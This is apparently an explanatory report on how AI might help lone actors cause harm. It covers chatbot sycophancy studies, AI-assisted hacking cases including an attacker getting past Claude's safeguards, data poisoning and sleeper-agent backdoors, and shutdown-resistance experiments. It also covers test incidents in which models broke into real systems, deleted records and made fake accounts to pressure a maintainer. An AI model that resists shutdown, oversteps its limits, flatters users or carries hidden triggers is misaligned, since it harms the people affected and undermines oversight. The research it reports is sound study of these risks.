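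Dukić and colleagues analysed what Arya wrote, but nobody seems to have measured its effect on users. Many of them probably chose it because they already agreed with it, which would limit how many people it converts. The Costello experiments suggest that it could persuade undecided people who talked to it. Dukić and colleagues also cite Jonathan Hall, the terrorism-law reviewer, whose annual report covering 2023 suggested that mainstream chatbots may pose a greater risk than ones that terrorists build. Mainstream chatbots certainly reach far more people.

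### Long conversations with ordinary chatbots

The nine mainstream systems did much better in ISD's tests. About one in 30 of their replies scored 4 or more, and none of these systems encouraged violence. Across all ten systems, the most common fault in the high-scoring replies was introducing or confirming a conspiracy theory.

The average score rose from 1.6 at the first prompt to 2.1 at the tenth. The three companion apps averaged 2.0, compared with 1.5 for general-purpose chatbots. The companion app Nomi's score rose by 1.5 points over ten prompts, and the app sometimes adopted views it had rejected at the start. Claude's score did not rise. The mainstream systems became no more careful when the supposed user moved from curiosity to thinking about action.

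Ten prompts is a short conversation compared with the thousands of messages that Chail and the Tumbler Ridge attacker each exchanged with a chatbot. The rise might level off soon after the tenth prompt or continue for months. The analysts also pressed harder when they noticed a weakness, which a determined user might do but a casual one would not. They ran only two conversations for each combination of system, subject and stage, so small differences between systems may be due to chance.

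### How a chatbot might deepen a grievance

Researchers have suggested that several features of chatbots could push a vulnerable person towards violence. Experiments on these features have studied ordinary volunteers and measured outcomes milder than violence.

The best-studied feature is sycophancy, where chatbots tell users what they want to hear, as they often do. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, including when the user described deceiving or harming someone. They then had 800 people discuss a real quarrel of their own with either a sycophantic chatbot or a non-sycophantic one. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than the others did, and about half a point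 less willing to make amends. The version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds a third experiment and brings the total to 2,405 people.

A chatbot's agreement may also harden political views. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, by Steve Rathje and his colleagues, bases that finding on three experiments with 3,285 people. The topics included gun control, abortion and immigration, according to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a theoretical model in which even a perfectly rational person can spiral into delusion when a chatbot confirms each new guess. The model shows that this is possible in principle, but not how often it happens.

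Other experiments suggest the opposite. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with AI made people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days, but found no sign that AI could make them more confident, even when it was instructed to. Human Progress quotes the abstract of an experiment with 1,500 people in which a chatbot's advice moved them away from their first inclinations, although the chatbot flattered them and favoured their side. Even an agreeable chatbot may mention considerations that a person had not thought of. The evidence that a chatbot's agreement makes people surer of their own conduct is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes their politics more extreme.

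Grievance also requires blaming someone. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested with 1,099 people whether an agreeable chatbot increases blame. After one conversation about a conflict, people who talked to an agreeable chatbot did not blame the other person in the conflict more than people who talked to a neutral one. Months of such conversations might have a different effect.

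A chatbot is also available at any hour, unlike a friend. No experiment seems to have isolated the effect of this, but *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. In the study, 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five days. They felt closer to the chatbot each day and found their conversations more intimate, whichever version they used. The study had no group without a chatbot, so people may simply have become used to the questions. One scheduled session a day is also very different from being able to talk at any hour for as long as one likes.

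Memory might strengthen a user's bond with a chatbot, because a chatbot that remembers a grievance can return to it. One of the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits alleges that ChatGPT's memory feature helped it build a detailed profile of the attacker. In a five-day study by Akbulut and colleagues, people felt no closer to a chatbot that remembered earlier sessions than to one that did not. Their rate of revealing personal information did rise faster with the chatbot that remembered, but the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance. In a three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people felt increasingly understood by a chatbot that forgot everything after each conversation. Memory therefore doesn't seem necessary for a bond to form, but five days is too short to show how months of remembered disclosures would affect the bond.

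In role-play, a chatbot takes on a character and stays in it, so violent talk can pass as fiction. The ISD tests come closest to measuring the effect of role-play, since the analysts set up the companion apps with loyal, edgy and non-judgemental characters. But the companions also differed from the general-purpose chatbots in their underlying models and safeguards, so the tests can't show how much of the companions' higher risk came from the characters. None of these studies compared the same model with and without a character, which would be a better test.

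Chatbots could also replace contact with people who might object to a violent idea or report it. Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to discuss personal problems with an agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot, or with none. After three weeks, people with the agreeable chatbot were nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from friends and family. They were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they spent no less time with other people. The trial therefore gave no evidence of the isolation that would make a dangerous person harder to notice, although lower satisfaction could lead to withdrawal later.

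Varga (2026), in *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot*, adds that extreme ideas may gradually come to seem normal, and that people may regard conclusions they reached with a chatbot as entirely their own. If so, they would see no outside influence to reject. This is plausible, but it is Varga's own framework rather than a finding, and he has a commercial interest in the subject. People in Velez's hidden campaign did notice some bias, though they might have noticed less if the chatbot had supported their views.

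### From a changed opinion to a violent act

Most people with radical opinions never act on them, as Varga acknowledges. In the experiment after Kirk's death, the conversations lowered belief in conspiracy theories but didn't change support for political violence, which was about 12 points in both the treated group and the group that had discussed something else. Support was already so low that it had little room to fall, so the result doesn't show that conspiracy belief and support for violence are unrelated. It does mean that measuring a change in conspiracy belief is a poor substitute for measuring a change in willingness to harm.

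Researchers can't ethically close this gap by trying to make people violent, and their precautions remove some of what they would need to study. In a pilot for their five-day trial, Akbulut and colleagues saw the chatbot sometimes heighten the emotion in a conversation, so they changed its instructions to stop it. Cheng and colleagues chose fairly minor quarrels to avoid distressing people. These decisions were proper, but they mean the published effects come from safer conversations than the ones described in the lawsuits.

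Researchers can avoid the problem by experimenting on machines. *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (2026) tested whether AI agents could make other AI agents more extreme. The targeted agents' support for violent protest fell at first, then rose slightly above the level in a comparison group after about ten turns. This is weak evidence about people, who have lives outside the conversation and may be held back by family or fear of prison. A trial on people could ethically test the opposite change by making a chatbot less agreeable for some troubled users and measuring whether their hostility falls.

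Attackers are so rare that even a perfect measurement of the average effect would not show whether chatbots push a few people towards violence. If, to use an invented figure, a chatbot pushed one user in 100,000 towards violence and left everyone else unchanged, a trial the size of Velez's would have about a 3% chance of including even one such person. Volunteers for online studies are also probably more stable than the people of most concern.

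A chatbot's average effect can also be small while its effect on the few people at the extreme is large. Suppose, as a crude assumption, that willingness to attack follows a bell curve and that only people more than five standard deviations above the average (about one person in 3.5 million) attack anyone. If a chatbot moved everyone up by 0.034 standard deviations, the size of the shift in the hidden campaign, the number of attackers would rise by about 19%. A shift of 0.36 would multiply it by six. If the chatbot moved only people near the middle, the average could rise by the same amount without changing the number of attackers. A chatbot that calmed most users could still cause more attacks if it inflamed a few.

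Records of real conversations could tell researchers more about the few people who become violent than another trial with volunteers could. AI companies hold the messages of some people who later carried out attacks, and of many more who wrote similar things and harmed nobody. Comparing the two groups could show whether chatbots answered them differently, though the people who became violent may also have been more disturbed from the start.

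## Records of individuals using AI for hacking and attacks on infrastructure

An AI agent can do more of the work in hacking than in other kinds of attack. Hacking with AI also leaves records, because AI companies can see what an agent did for a user, and attackers sometimes leave their files where security firms can find them.

The greatest worry concerns critical infrastructure, meaning the systems a society can't function without, such as electricity, water, hospitals, transport and communications.

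### Office networks and control systems

A water company usually has two computer networks. The office network holds email, bills and customer records. The other, which engineers call operational technology, runs the pumps and valves. Someone who breaks into the office network can steal data or lock staff out of their files, but the water keeps flowing. To stop the water, the intruder would normally have to reach the second network, understand the equipment there and keep engineers from taking over by hand.

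An attack on an office network can still disrupt services. In May 2021 criminals attacked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the eastern United States, and the company shut the pipeline down for several days as a precaution. A hospital that loses access to its records may have to turn patients away.

A few people can also damage infrastructure without hacking. In April 2013 someone fired rifles at the Metcalf electrical substation near San Jose, California, and knocked out 17 transformers. The damage cost more than $15 million, but the utility rerouted power and avoided a major blackout. In December 2022 gunfire at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, cut off power to about 45,000 customers, some of them for days. The number of attackers is uncertain in both cases. By comparison, the Russian state hackers who attacked Ukraine's grid in 2015 prepared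 for months and cut off power to about 225,000 customers for a few hours.

At least one person caused physical disruption by hacking long before chatbots existed. In 2000 Vitek Boden took control of sewage pumping stations in Maroochy Shire, Australia, and released about 800,000 litres of raw sewage. He knew the system because he had worked for the contractor that installed it, and he had a grievance because the local council had turned him down for a job. An AI system might give an outsider some of that knowledge.

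### Single operators with many victims

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes one criminal who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against at least 17 organisations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Claude looked for weak points, helped the criminal get into networks, and copied and sorted the data. It then analysed the victims' finances to work out how much to demand. In ransom notes, the criminal demanded between $75,000 and more than $500,000 and threatened to publish the data.

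The criminal was probably not a novice, since they gave Claude a file of preferred methods. The case is therefore better evidence that AI can replace a team's labour than that it can replace skill. Anthropic says only that the operation "potentially" affected the 17 organisations, and it doesn't say whether any victim paid or how many break-ins failed. The criminal threatened to publish stolen data instead of locking the victims' computers. Locking the computers would have been more likely to interrupt medical care.

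An attacker investigated by Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, seems to have been less able. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes break-ins at more than 600 firewalls (devices meant to keep intruders out of a network) in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. AWS believes the attacker was a Russian-speaking individual or small group with low to medium skill, seeking money. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to plan the attacks and write the software for them. There was so much of this software that AWS would normally have suspected a well-funded team.

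The firewalls had weak passwords and no second check on who was logging in. In several organisations the attacker copied every user's credentials and tried to reach the backups, which criminals often do before locking a victim's files. AWS doesn't report that the attacker locked any. Better-protected targets were mostly too difficult for the attacker, whose notes record repeated failures against up-to-date systems. AWS found that the attacker could not adapt when an AI-written plan didn't fit the situation.

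When an attack failed, the attacker moved on to easier victims. A thief can do this because money from any company will do. Someone with a grievance against a particular company or town has far fewer targets to choose from, and if those are well defended, AI that mainly helps with easy targets may not be enough. The 600 break-ins are therefore weak evidence of what the same person could have done to one chosen power company.

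A third case was politically motivated. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026, describes a French-speaking activist who targeted 42 European political parties, media organisations and think tanks and broke into at least 14 of them. The activist used Claude to help find and test a previously unknown flaw in common website software, and exploited it on at least four sites. The activist ran the campaign for a month using AI access stolen from paying customers.

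The stolen material included details of party donors and members and about 140,000 records of people's political opinions. The activist then built a search engine that combined this material with tens of millions of other records, many from earlier leaks, so that anyone could look up people connected with a political movement. The search engine could indirectly cause physical harm if someone used it to find a victim, but Anthropic doesn't report any such attack.

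Anthropic presents these cases under the heading "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". The activist's case supports that claim better than the firewall case does, but the published account doesn't show how well the activist could program without help. Skilled individuals could do similar things before AI. In 2015 a hacker using the name Phineas Fisher, who claimed to work alone, broke into the Italian spyware company Hacking Team and published about 400 gigabytes of its data.

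### The breaches in Mexico

Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, discovered the largest reported theft when it found the attacker's conversations with Claude publicly accessible online. It concluded that the attacker had broken into federal and state bodies in Mexico, starting in December 2025. According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), the attacker took 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico has about 130 million people, so some of those records must be duplicates or concern companies or people who have died.

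According to Gambit, AI tools did the vast majority of the technical work, but Cybersecurity Dive reports that the attacker used manual methods to get into several of the organisations, which suggests some hacking skill. Some of Claude's replies contained objections, including one that legitimate security testers have no reason to hide what they do. The attacker eventually got past the model's safeguards, and Claude then ran thousands of commands on government networks.

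Anthropic investigated and banned the accounts, so the misuse is well established. The extent of the damage is less certain. According to SC Media, Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute dismissed the reported breach, and the state of Jalisco denied that anyone had broken into its systems. Public bodies have an obvious reason to deny a breach, but Gambit also had a reason to publicise it, since it announced $61 million in funding on the day it published its findings. OpenAI said its models had refused the attacker's requests, while Gambit described ChatGPT giving useful advice, and both accounts could be true if they concern different requests.

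The campaign may not have been the work of one person. Claims Journal describes a single unknown user, while Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government and private citizen records* attributes it to a small group. Nobody has publicly identified the attacker or attackers.

One victim was the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area. Gambit asked Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, to examine that break-in. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 files, mostly attack software that AI had written. The attacker got into the utility's office network in January 2026 and then asked Claude to survey it. Within hours, Claude identified a server connected to the utility's industrial systems as a valuable target. It read the manufacturer's documents and tried repeatedly to log in, but every attempt failed. Dragos found no evidence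 that the attacker reached the equipment that runs the water system.

The attacker had shown no interest in industrial equipment and no real knowledge of it, so Claude supplied some of what Boden had learned on the job when it identified what the server was for and why it mattered. But even with the right password, the attacker would have needed to know which settings to change and how the utility's staff would respond. Dragos concluded that the AI had sped up familiar methods but had not provided any new ability specific to industrial systems.

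### Whether anyone has caused physical disruption

No individual is publicly known to have used AI to cut off power or water, or to cause any other physical disruption by hacking. In spring 2026 Dragos said it had not observed attackers with AI that could disrupt infrastructure autonomously. The cases Anthropic published in September don't include such a disruption either.

The closest case to an attack on infrastructure is a claim by criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money. After breaking into an energy company, they said they could control the current of electric-vehicle chargers in customers' homes. Anthropic doesn't report that they proved this or that they ever controlled the chargers.

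The lack of cases partly reflects attackers' motives, since most of the people in these records wanted money or data. A criminal gains little from cutting off a town's water unless somebody pays to have it restored. Someone who wants to cause a blackout may not choose hacking, since gunfire was enough in Moore County. When GAO's testers asked chatbots for ways to attack the grid, the resulting plans also relied on a drone and firearms. Someone may also have used AI in an attack on infrastructure without investigators finding out.

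### What company records leave out

Case studies are a poor way to judge whether this kind of misuse is growing, and Anthropic says it chose its cases because they were notable, not typical. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Anthropic employees Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed a larger set of records, covering 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account on the user's intent and skill, how much the model could help and how much harm might result. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

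Most of the 832 users wanted help before an attack. About two-thirds used Claude to develop malicious software, while only 54 used it to move between computers inside a victim's network. That smaller group had the highest average risk score. Skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the score. This is consistent with unskilled people now being able to do more, but Claude rated users' skill from their messages, and the messages of people who let an AI agent do the work contain little evidence of their skill.

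The rise from 33% to 56% doesn't show that hackers in general became more dangerous, because the 832 accounts are only those that left enough detail to analyse, and nobody knows how many other users did the same things undetected. In a hypothetical case, 200 serious and 800 minor offenders use a chatbot in each half of the year. The company catches 100 serious and 200 minor offenders in the first half, so a third of those caught are serious. If it then concentrates on the worst cases and catches 160 serious and 125 minor offenders in the second half, the share rises to 56% although the users haven't changed. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase, but they also saw more users asking for help inside victims' networks.

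Each company also sees only the use of its own product. The Mexican attacker and the firewall attacker both used more than one AI service, and no company can see what people do with an open-weight model on their own computers. An account may not correspond to one person. One account that Anthropic investigated in another context belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. One person can also open many accounts, and someone using a stolen account may look like its rightful owner.

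Anthropic argues that small groups now differ from state-backed ones more in intent than in sophistication. One of its cases suggests that state backing may still matter. A Russian espionage group broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi, partly to reach guests connected with Ukraine, and spent several days working out how a drone's vision system was built. A lone hacker with an AI agent could perhaps copy some of these methods, but would have no state to choose the targets or use the designs.

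### Five cases in biology

Anthropic's September 2026 report also describes five cases of possible misuse of its product for biological weapons, which Anthropic believes are the first such cases any company has published about its own product. All five involve working scientists. Three cases involved research on viruses, including bird flu and relatives of smallpox, and two involved work on toxins. Anthropic doesn't assert that any of the scientists meant harm, but it was concerned because the research could make a virus or toxin more dangerous, some of it had links to state or military institutions, and the users had hidden their locations to reach a service unavailable in their countries.

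The help varied a good deal. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but Anthropic's filters blocked this work on its stronger models, and the company judged that the weaker ones gave mostly clerical help. In the smallpox-related case, a newer model drafted a whole grant application in about an hour. The filters blocked almost none of the toxin work, because Anthropic had designed them to keep novices away from known weapons, and these were experts designing new molecules that might also become medicines.

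The physician Céline Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, quotes Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, who said nobody could determine from these cases whether the research was connected to a weapons programme. The viruses and other agents already threaten public health, so there are good reasons to study them. Scientists may have hidden their location simply because they wanted the best available tools.

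The five cases are very weak evidence about lone attackers, because none of the users is known to have had a grievance or planned an attack, and all had training and institutional support that most lone actors lack. The cases are more relevant to the rare attacker who is an insider. If Bruce Ivins, a government microbiologist, sent the anthrax letters and had been able to use a chatbot, his questions might have looked much like his colleagues'. Anthropic concludes that filters can't reliably detect intent in such technical work and wants to limit its most capable biology tools to trusted users. That would exclude most novices and outsiders, but probably would not have excluded someone in Ivins's position.

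### Tests on simulated networks

Misuse records show what attackers did with the models they had access to. None of the hacking or biology cases that Anthropic documented involved its most powerful models, Fable and Mythos. Tests give an earlier indication of what stronger models could help attackers do.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of hacking tasks that AI models can complete on their own, based on how long a human expert would need. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 had revised the estimate to every 4.7 months. The revision raises the implied growth over a year from nearly threefold to nearly sixfold. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either estimate predicted, but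 AISI could not say whether they marked a new trend.

AISI also builds simulated networks and asks models to attack them from start to finish. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company in six of ten attempts. It was the first model to complete a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate for the second attack could plausibly be from about 7% to 65%.

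This is the best evidence that AI could one day help someone who lacks Boden's knowledge to disrupt a plant, but the simulations are easier than real attacks in important ways. The model starts with access to the network, and AISI notes that the simulations have no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. In Monterrey, a login page stopped a weaker model. AI agents have, however, broken into real organisations' systems during tests that went wrong.

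A person acting alone may not be able to use the best models for hacking, since Anthropic does not offer Mythos Preview to the public. Open-weight models would avoid that restriction. In mid-2026 AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. If that gap held, an open model would match any given closed model within about half a year. AISI warned that it could not predict whether open models would repeat the latest jump. Kimi K3, the open-weight model released in July, was still well behind the leading American models.

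### Gains for defenders

The same ability helps defenders find weaknesses before attackers do. When AISI used several models to test its own systems, the models found critical flaws that staff had missed, which AISI has since fixed. The models also produced many doubtful reports, so experienced engineers had to check the findings. A small-town water company may have no such engineers, and it may be unable to replace old equipment even when it knows about a flaw.

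Many of the attacks in these records would have failed against ordinary precautions. The firewall attacker relied on weak passwords and gave up on systems with current updates. Several attackers were also careless. AWS and Gambit got their findings from plans or conversations that the attackers had left where others could read them. More careful attackers would be harder to study, so the published cases probably include too few of them.

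AI can also get past some defences through repeated attempts. According to Anthropic, the Russian espionage group's AI agents checked whether security software had detected the group's tools and rebuilt any it had flagged until they went undetected. A lone attacker with a similar system could keep trying without needing to understand why each version had failed. Dragos advises utilities not to rely only on keeping intruders out but also to watch for unusual activity inside their control networks, because AI shortens the time between a break-in to office systems and an attempt to reach the machinery.

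## Experiments on hidden behaviour and resistance to shutdown in AI systems

In the cases that companies have published, hackers mostly used AI agents as tools, and the agents did roughly what the hackers asked. Two properties of AI systems could let one person do more harm than this. First, a model may have learned a behaviour that its developer doesn't know about and that an individual may have planted. Second, an agent with a harmful aim may go further than its user meant, or be hard to stop.

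Both links to lone actors are inferences. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers planted the hidden behaviour or staged the shutdown, and from accidents during tests. Opacity is a concern here because it can hide a fault, though opaque decisions can also leave people aggrieved, as Veilleux-Lepage argues.

Some real cases come close to the first link. In July 2025 someone inserted an instruction to delete users' files and cloud data into Amazon's AI coding assistant, and Amazon sent the altered version to customers before noticing. The company said an error in the added code kept it from running. A year earlier ByteDance, which owns TikTok, had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of AI models. But the Amazon intruder changed the software around a model rather than the model itself, and the ByteDance intern had access that few people have.

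### Planting a behaviour through training data

Developers take much of their training text from the web, where anyone can publish. A person attempting data poisoning could plant documents that link an unusual phrase, called a trigger, to some behaviour. A model trained on them may show that behaviour whenever the trigger appears and otherwise act normally. Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the behaviour. In a hypothetical case where the trigger occurs in one prompt in a billion and testers send a million prompts, they have about a 0.1% chance of encountering it.

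*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned samples an attacker needs stays nearly constant as models and their training sets grow. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would put large models out of an individual's reach. The team, which included researchers from Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned) on between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

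The attack worked with about 250 poisoned documents at every training set size tested. If it had required a fixed share of the data, an attacker who needed 250 documents for the smallest training set would have needed almost 11,000 for the largest. One person could write 250 documents in a few weeks, or much faster with a chatbot.

The planted behaviour was harmless, since the trigger only made the models produce gibberish. A harmful behaviour, such as writing subtly faulty code for a particular kind of customer, is more complicated and might need many more documents. The largest model in the study was also small compared with leading companies' models, so the result may not hold for those. The researchers put the documents into the training data themselves, whereas an outsider would have to get them past a company's filters.

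The further training that companies give a model after this first stage may not remove a planted behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. Training the models against it could teach them to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find. However, Hubinger's team controlled the whole training process and could make the behaviour as robust as they liked.

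Poisoning a large company's model would be a poor way for most lone actors to cause harm. The attacker would have to wait months for the company to collect the data, train the model and release it, and might never learn whether the attempt had worked. They could not choose who used the model or for what, so someone with a grievance against an employer or a politician would gain little. The method would suit a patient person who wanted to harm many strangers, and it would raise the average damage per success in the formula for yearly harm.

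A person can plant hidden behaviour more directly in an open-weight model, by retraining a downloaded copy and sharing it. Souly and colleagues found that in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts an existing model, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data. However, fewer people would use a stranger's copy than a famous company's chatbot, and a business running something important has good reason to avoid such a copy.

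### How well developers can inspect a model

Developers can look for hidden behaviour by reading what a model writes, including its chain of thought, which is the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. They can also examine the model's internal activity as it runs, an approach called interpretability.

Access to a model's internals and training data makes a large difference to whether auditors can find a hidden objective. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that had this access succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, failed. All the teams knew there was something to find, whereas a company checking its own model for sabotage would not know whether there was.

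Anthropic reported on its *Alignment Science Blog* in January 2026 that its pre-release audits can catch a model trained to sabotage the company overtly. That is a useful minimum standard, but someone who planted a behaviour would try to hide it.

Reading a model's output may also become less informative. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes that his team and others increasingly fear this, because more of a model's thinking may not appear in its written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has also reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

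Interpretability could make up for some of this loss, but its researchers have lowered their ambitions. Anthropic's team used to aim mainly to understand fully how models work. According to Lindsey, it now concentrates on problems where it can help within about 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that doesn't appear in a model's reasoning. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a similar move by Google DeepMind's team away from complete reverse-engineering. Without a complete account of how a model works, developers can search for particular faults but can't show that none remain.

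The available tools are also hard to interpret. One that Anthropic used in 2026 describes a model's internal activity in ordinary sentences, but these descriptions are sometimes fabricated. Another only measures how strongly the activity resembles the activity that normally comes before a particular word. The company treats the results as meaningful when both tools identify the same idea, and otherwise relies more on the model's chain of thought.

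Lindsey writes that alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as its developer intends, often generalises poorly, so developers can't assume that good behaviour in one setting carries over to another. Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A model might therefore refuse to help with an attack when a user asks outright, but still do something harmful twenty hours into a technical task.

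### ChaosGPT

In the best-known case of someone giving an agent a destructive aim, a user told ChaosGPT to destroy humanity in 2023. The Decoder described ChaosGPT as a modified version of Auto-GPT, a program that lets a language model prompt itself through a series of steps. It ran on GPT-3.5 and could browse the web, save files, run code and communicate with other agents. The user also assigned it the character of a power-hungry, manipulative AI and showed the results on YouTube.

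According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2*, ChaosGPT planned to find the most destructive weapons and, after a few searches, settled on the Tsar Bomba, an old Soviet nuclear bomb. It had no way to get one, and the worst it could do was tweet about it. The user was probably joking or making a point, so the case is weak evidence of how many people would seriously try this.

The newsletter's main point is that one person was enough. This is Bostrom's argument about the apocalyptic residual, except that the person needs no plan because the agent makes one. Agents have become much more persistent since ChaosGPT. In the Anthropic tests that went wrong in 2026, a single agent worked on one hacking exercise for 10 to 34 hours.

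### The dispute over resistance to shutdown

An AI agent on a rented computer may keep running after its user is arrested, without resisting shutdown, until the money runs out or somebody finds it. Shutdown resistance would make the agent harder to stop even at that point.

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, tested whether models would resist being shut down. It gave them simple problems to solve and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it interfered with the shutdown and went on to answer more problems. In results from May 2025, OpenAI's codex-mini resisted in 12 of 100 runs, o3 in 7 and o4-mini in 1, although the instructions told them to allow the shutdown. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time. When Palisade left that instruction out, Claude resisted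 in 3 runs and Gemini in 9.

Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials of thirteen models. Rates of interference with shutdown varied widely between models and changed with the strength and clarity of the instruction to allow it. The highest rate under an explicit instruction not to interfere was 97%. Models were also less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where a developer puts standing rules, than when it was in the user's message. This surprised the researchers because developers generally want the system prompt to take priority.

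In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind researchers attributed much of this resistance to ambiguous instructions. They read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in Palisade's set-up and concluded that the model was misguidedly trying to finish what it took to be its main task. When they stated in the prompt that allowing shutdown took priority over the task, the resistance disappeared. They reported the same result for o3 and o4-mini.

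Palisade had also tried clearer wording, including an instruction that shutdown should take priority over any other instruction. This reduced resistance, but OpenAI's reasoning models often still failed to comply. The 97% figure in its later paper is stronger evidence, because it shows that at least one model kept interfering after being explicitly told not to. It doesn't show that any model had a general wish to survive, since all of them had an unfinished task.

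*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) accepts that some leading systems may resist shutdown in some situations, but argues that most results for the other twelve of the thirteen models might well be evidence against widespread resistance. It also distinguishes the experimental finding from the much stronger claim that future systems will resist shutdown when resisting would cause a catastrophe. A model that disobeys a confusing order while solving maths problems may behave differently when the order and the reasons for it are clear.

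A clear instruction to allow shutdown can stop some models from resisting it without removing the cause of the resistance. The model may still treat staying on as useful for its task, and comply only because the instruction outweighs that consideration. In cases of misuse, a hostile user writes the instructions, and wouldn't tell an agent to prioritise shutdown but might tell it to keep going whatever happened. A model that puts finishing a malicious user's task first could resist shutdown without any wish of its own to survive.

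The experiments also placed the shutdown mechanism where the models could access it. A company that runs a model can stop it from outside by closing the account or turning off the computers. Nothing in Palisade's tests suggests that the models could have prevented that. An open-weight model on someone's own computer would be harder for the authorities to stop, mostly because they would first have to find the computer.

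### Models that attacked real systems during tests

By 2026, agents had done more serious things than interfere with a script. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic checked its own tests and found that Claude models had got into the systems of three real organisations. It later found a fourth incident.

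All four took place during exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a piece of secret data. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. The models ran without the filters that normally block hacking on Anthropic's public products.

Anthropic's September review describes how four of its models attacked real systems. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository that programmers around the world use. Fifteen outside systems installed it, all apparently belonging to security firms that scan new software, and the model used one firm's leaked credentials to enter its database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts, then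 stopped when it worked out that they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, which is almost the opposite of resisting shutdown, but failed and then broke into other organisations' systems.

In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it no longer accepted this explanation. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems, whereas the model had clearly recognised such evidence only about 1% of the time during the incident. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever allowed it to continue, and that the model pursued the task recklessly.

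The review found no sign that the models had coordinated, hidden their actions or pursued any goal beyond the exercise. A second, wider search of 481 million transcripts found no other incident as serious. The company believes that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to hack anything. This is less reassuring about malicious use, because a lone attacker would give the model that instruction.

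UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a separate incident. On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers during a hacking test. AISI had run the test 122 times with several models, and in ten of those runs an agent had acted against real people or organisations without authorisation. Nine of the ten involved Mythos 5, which had 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

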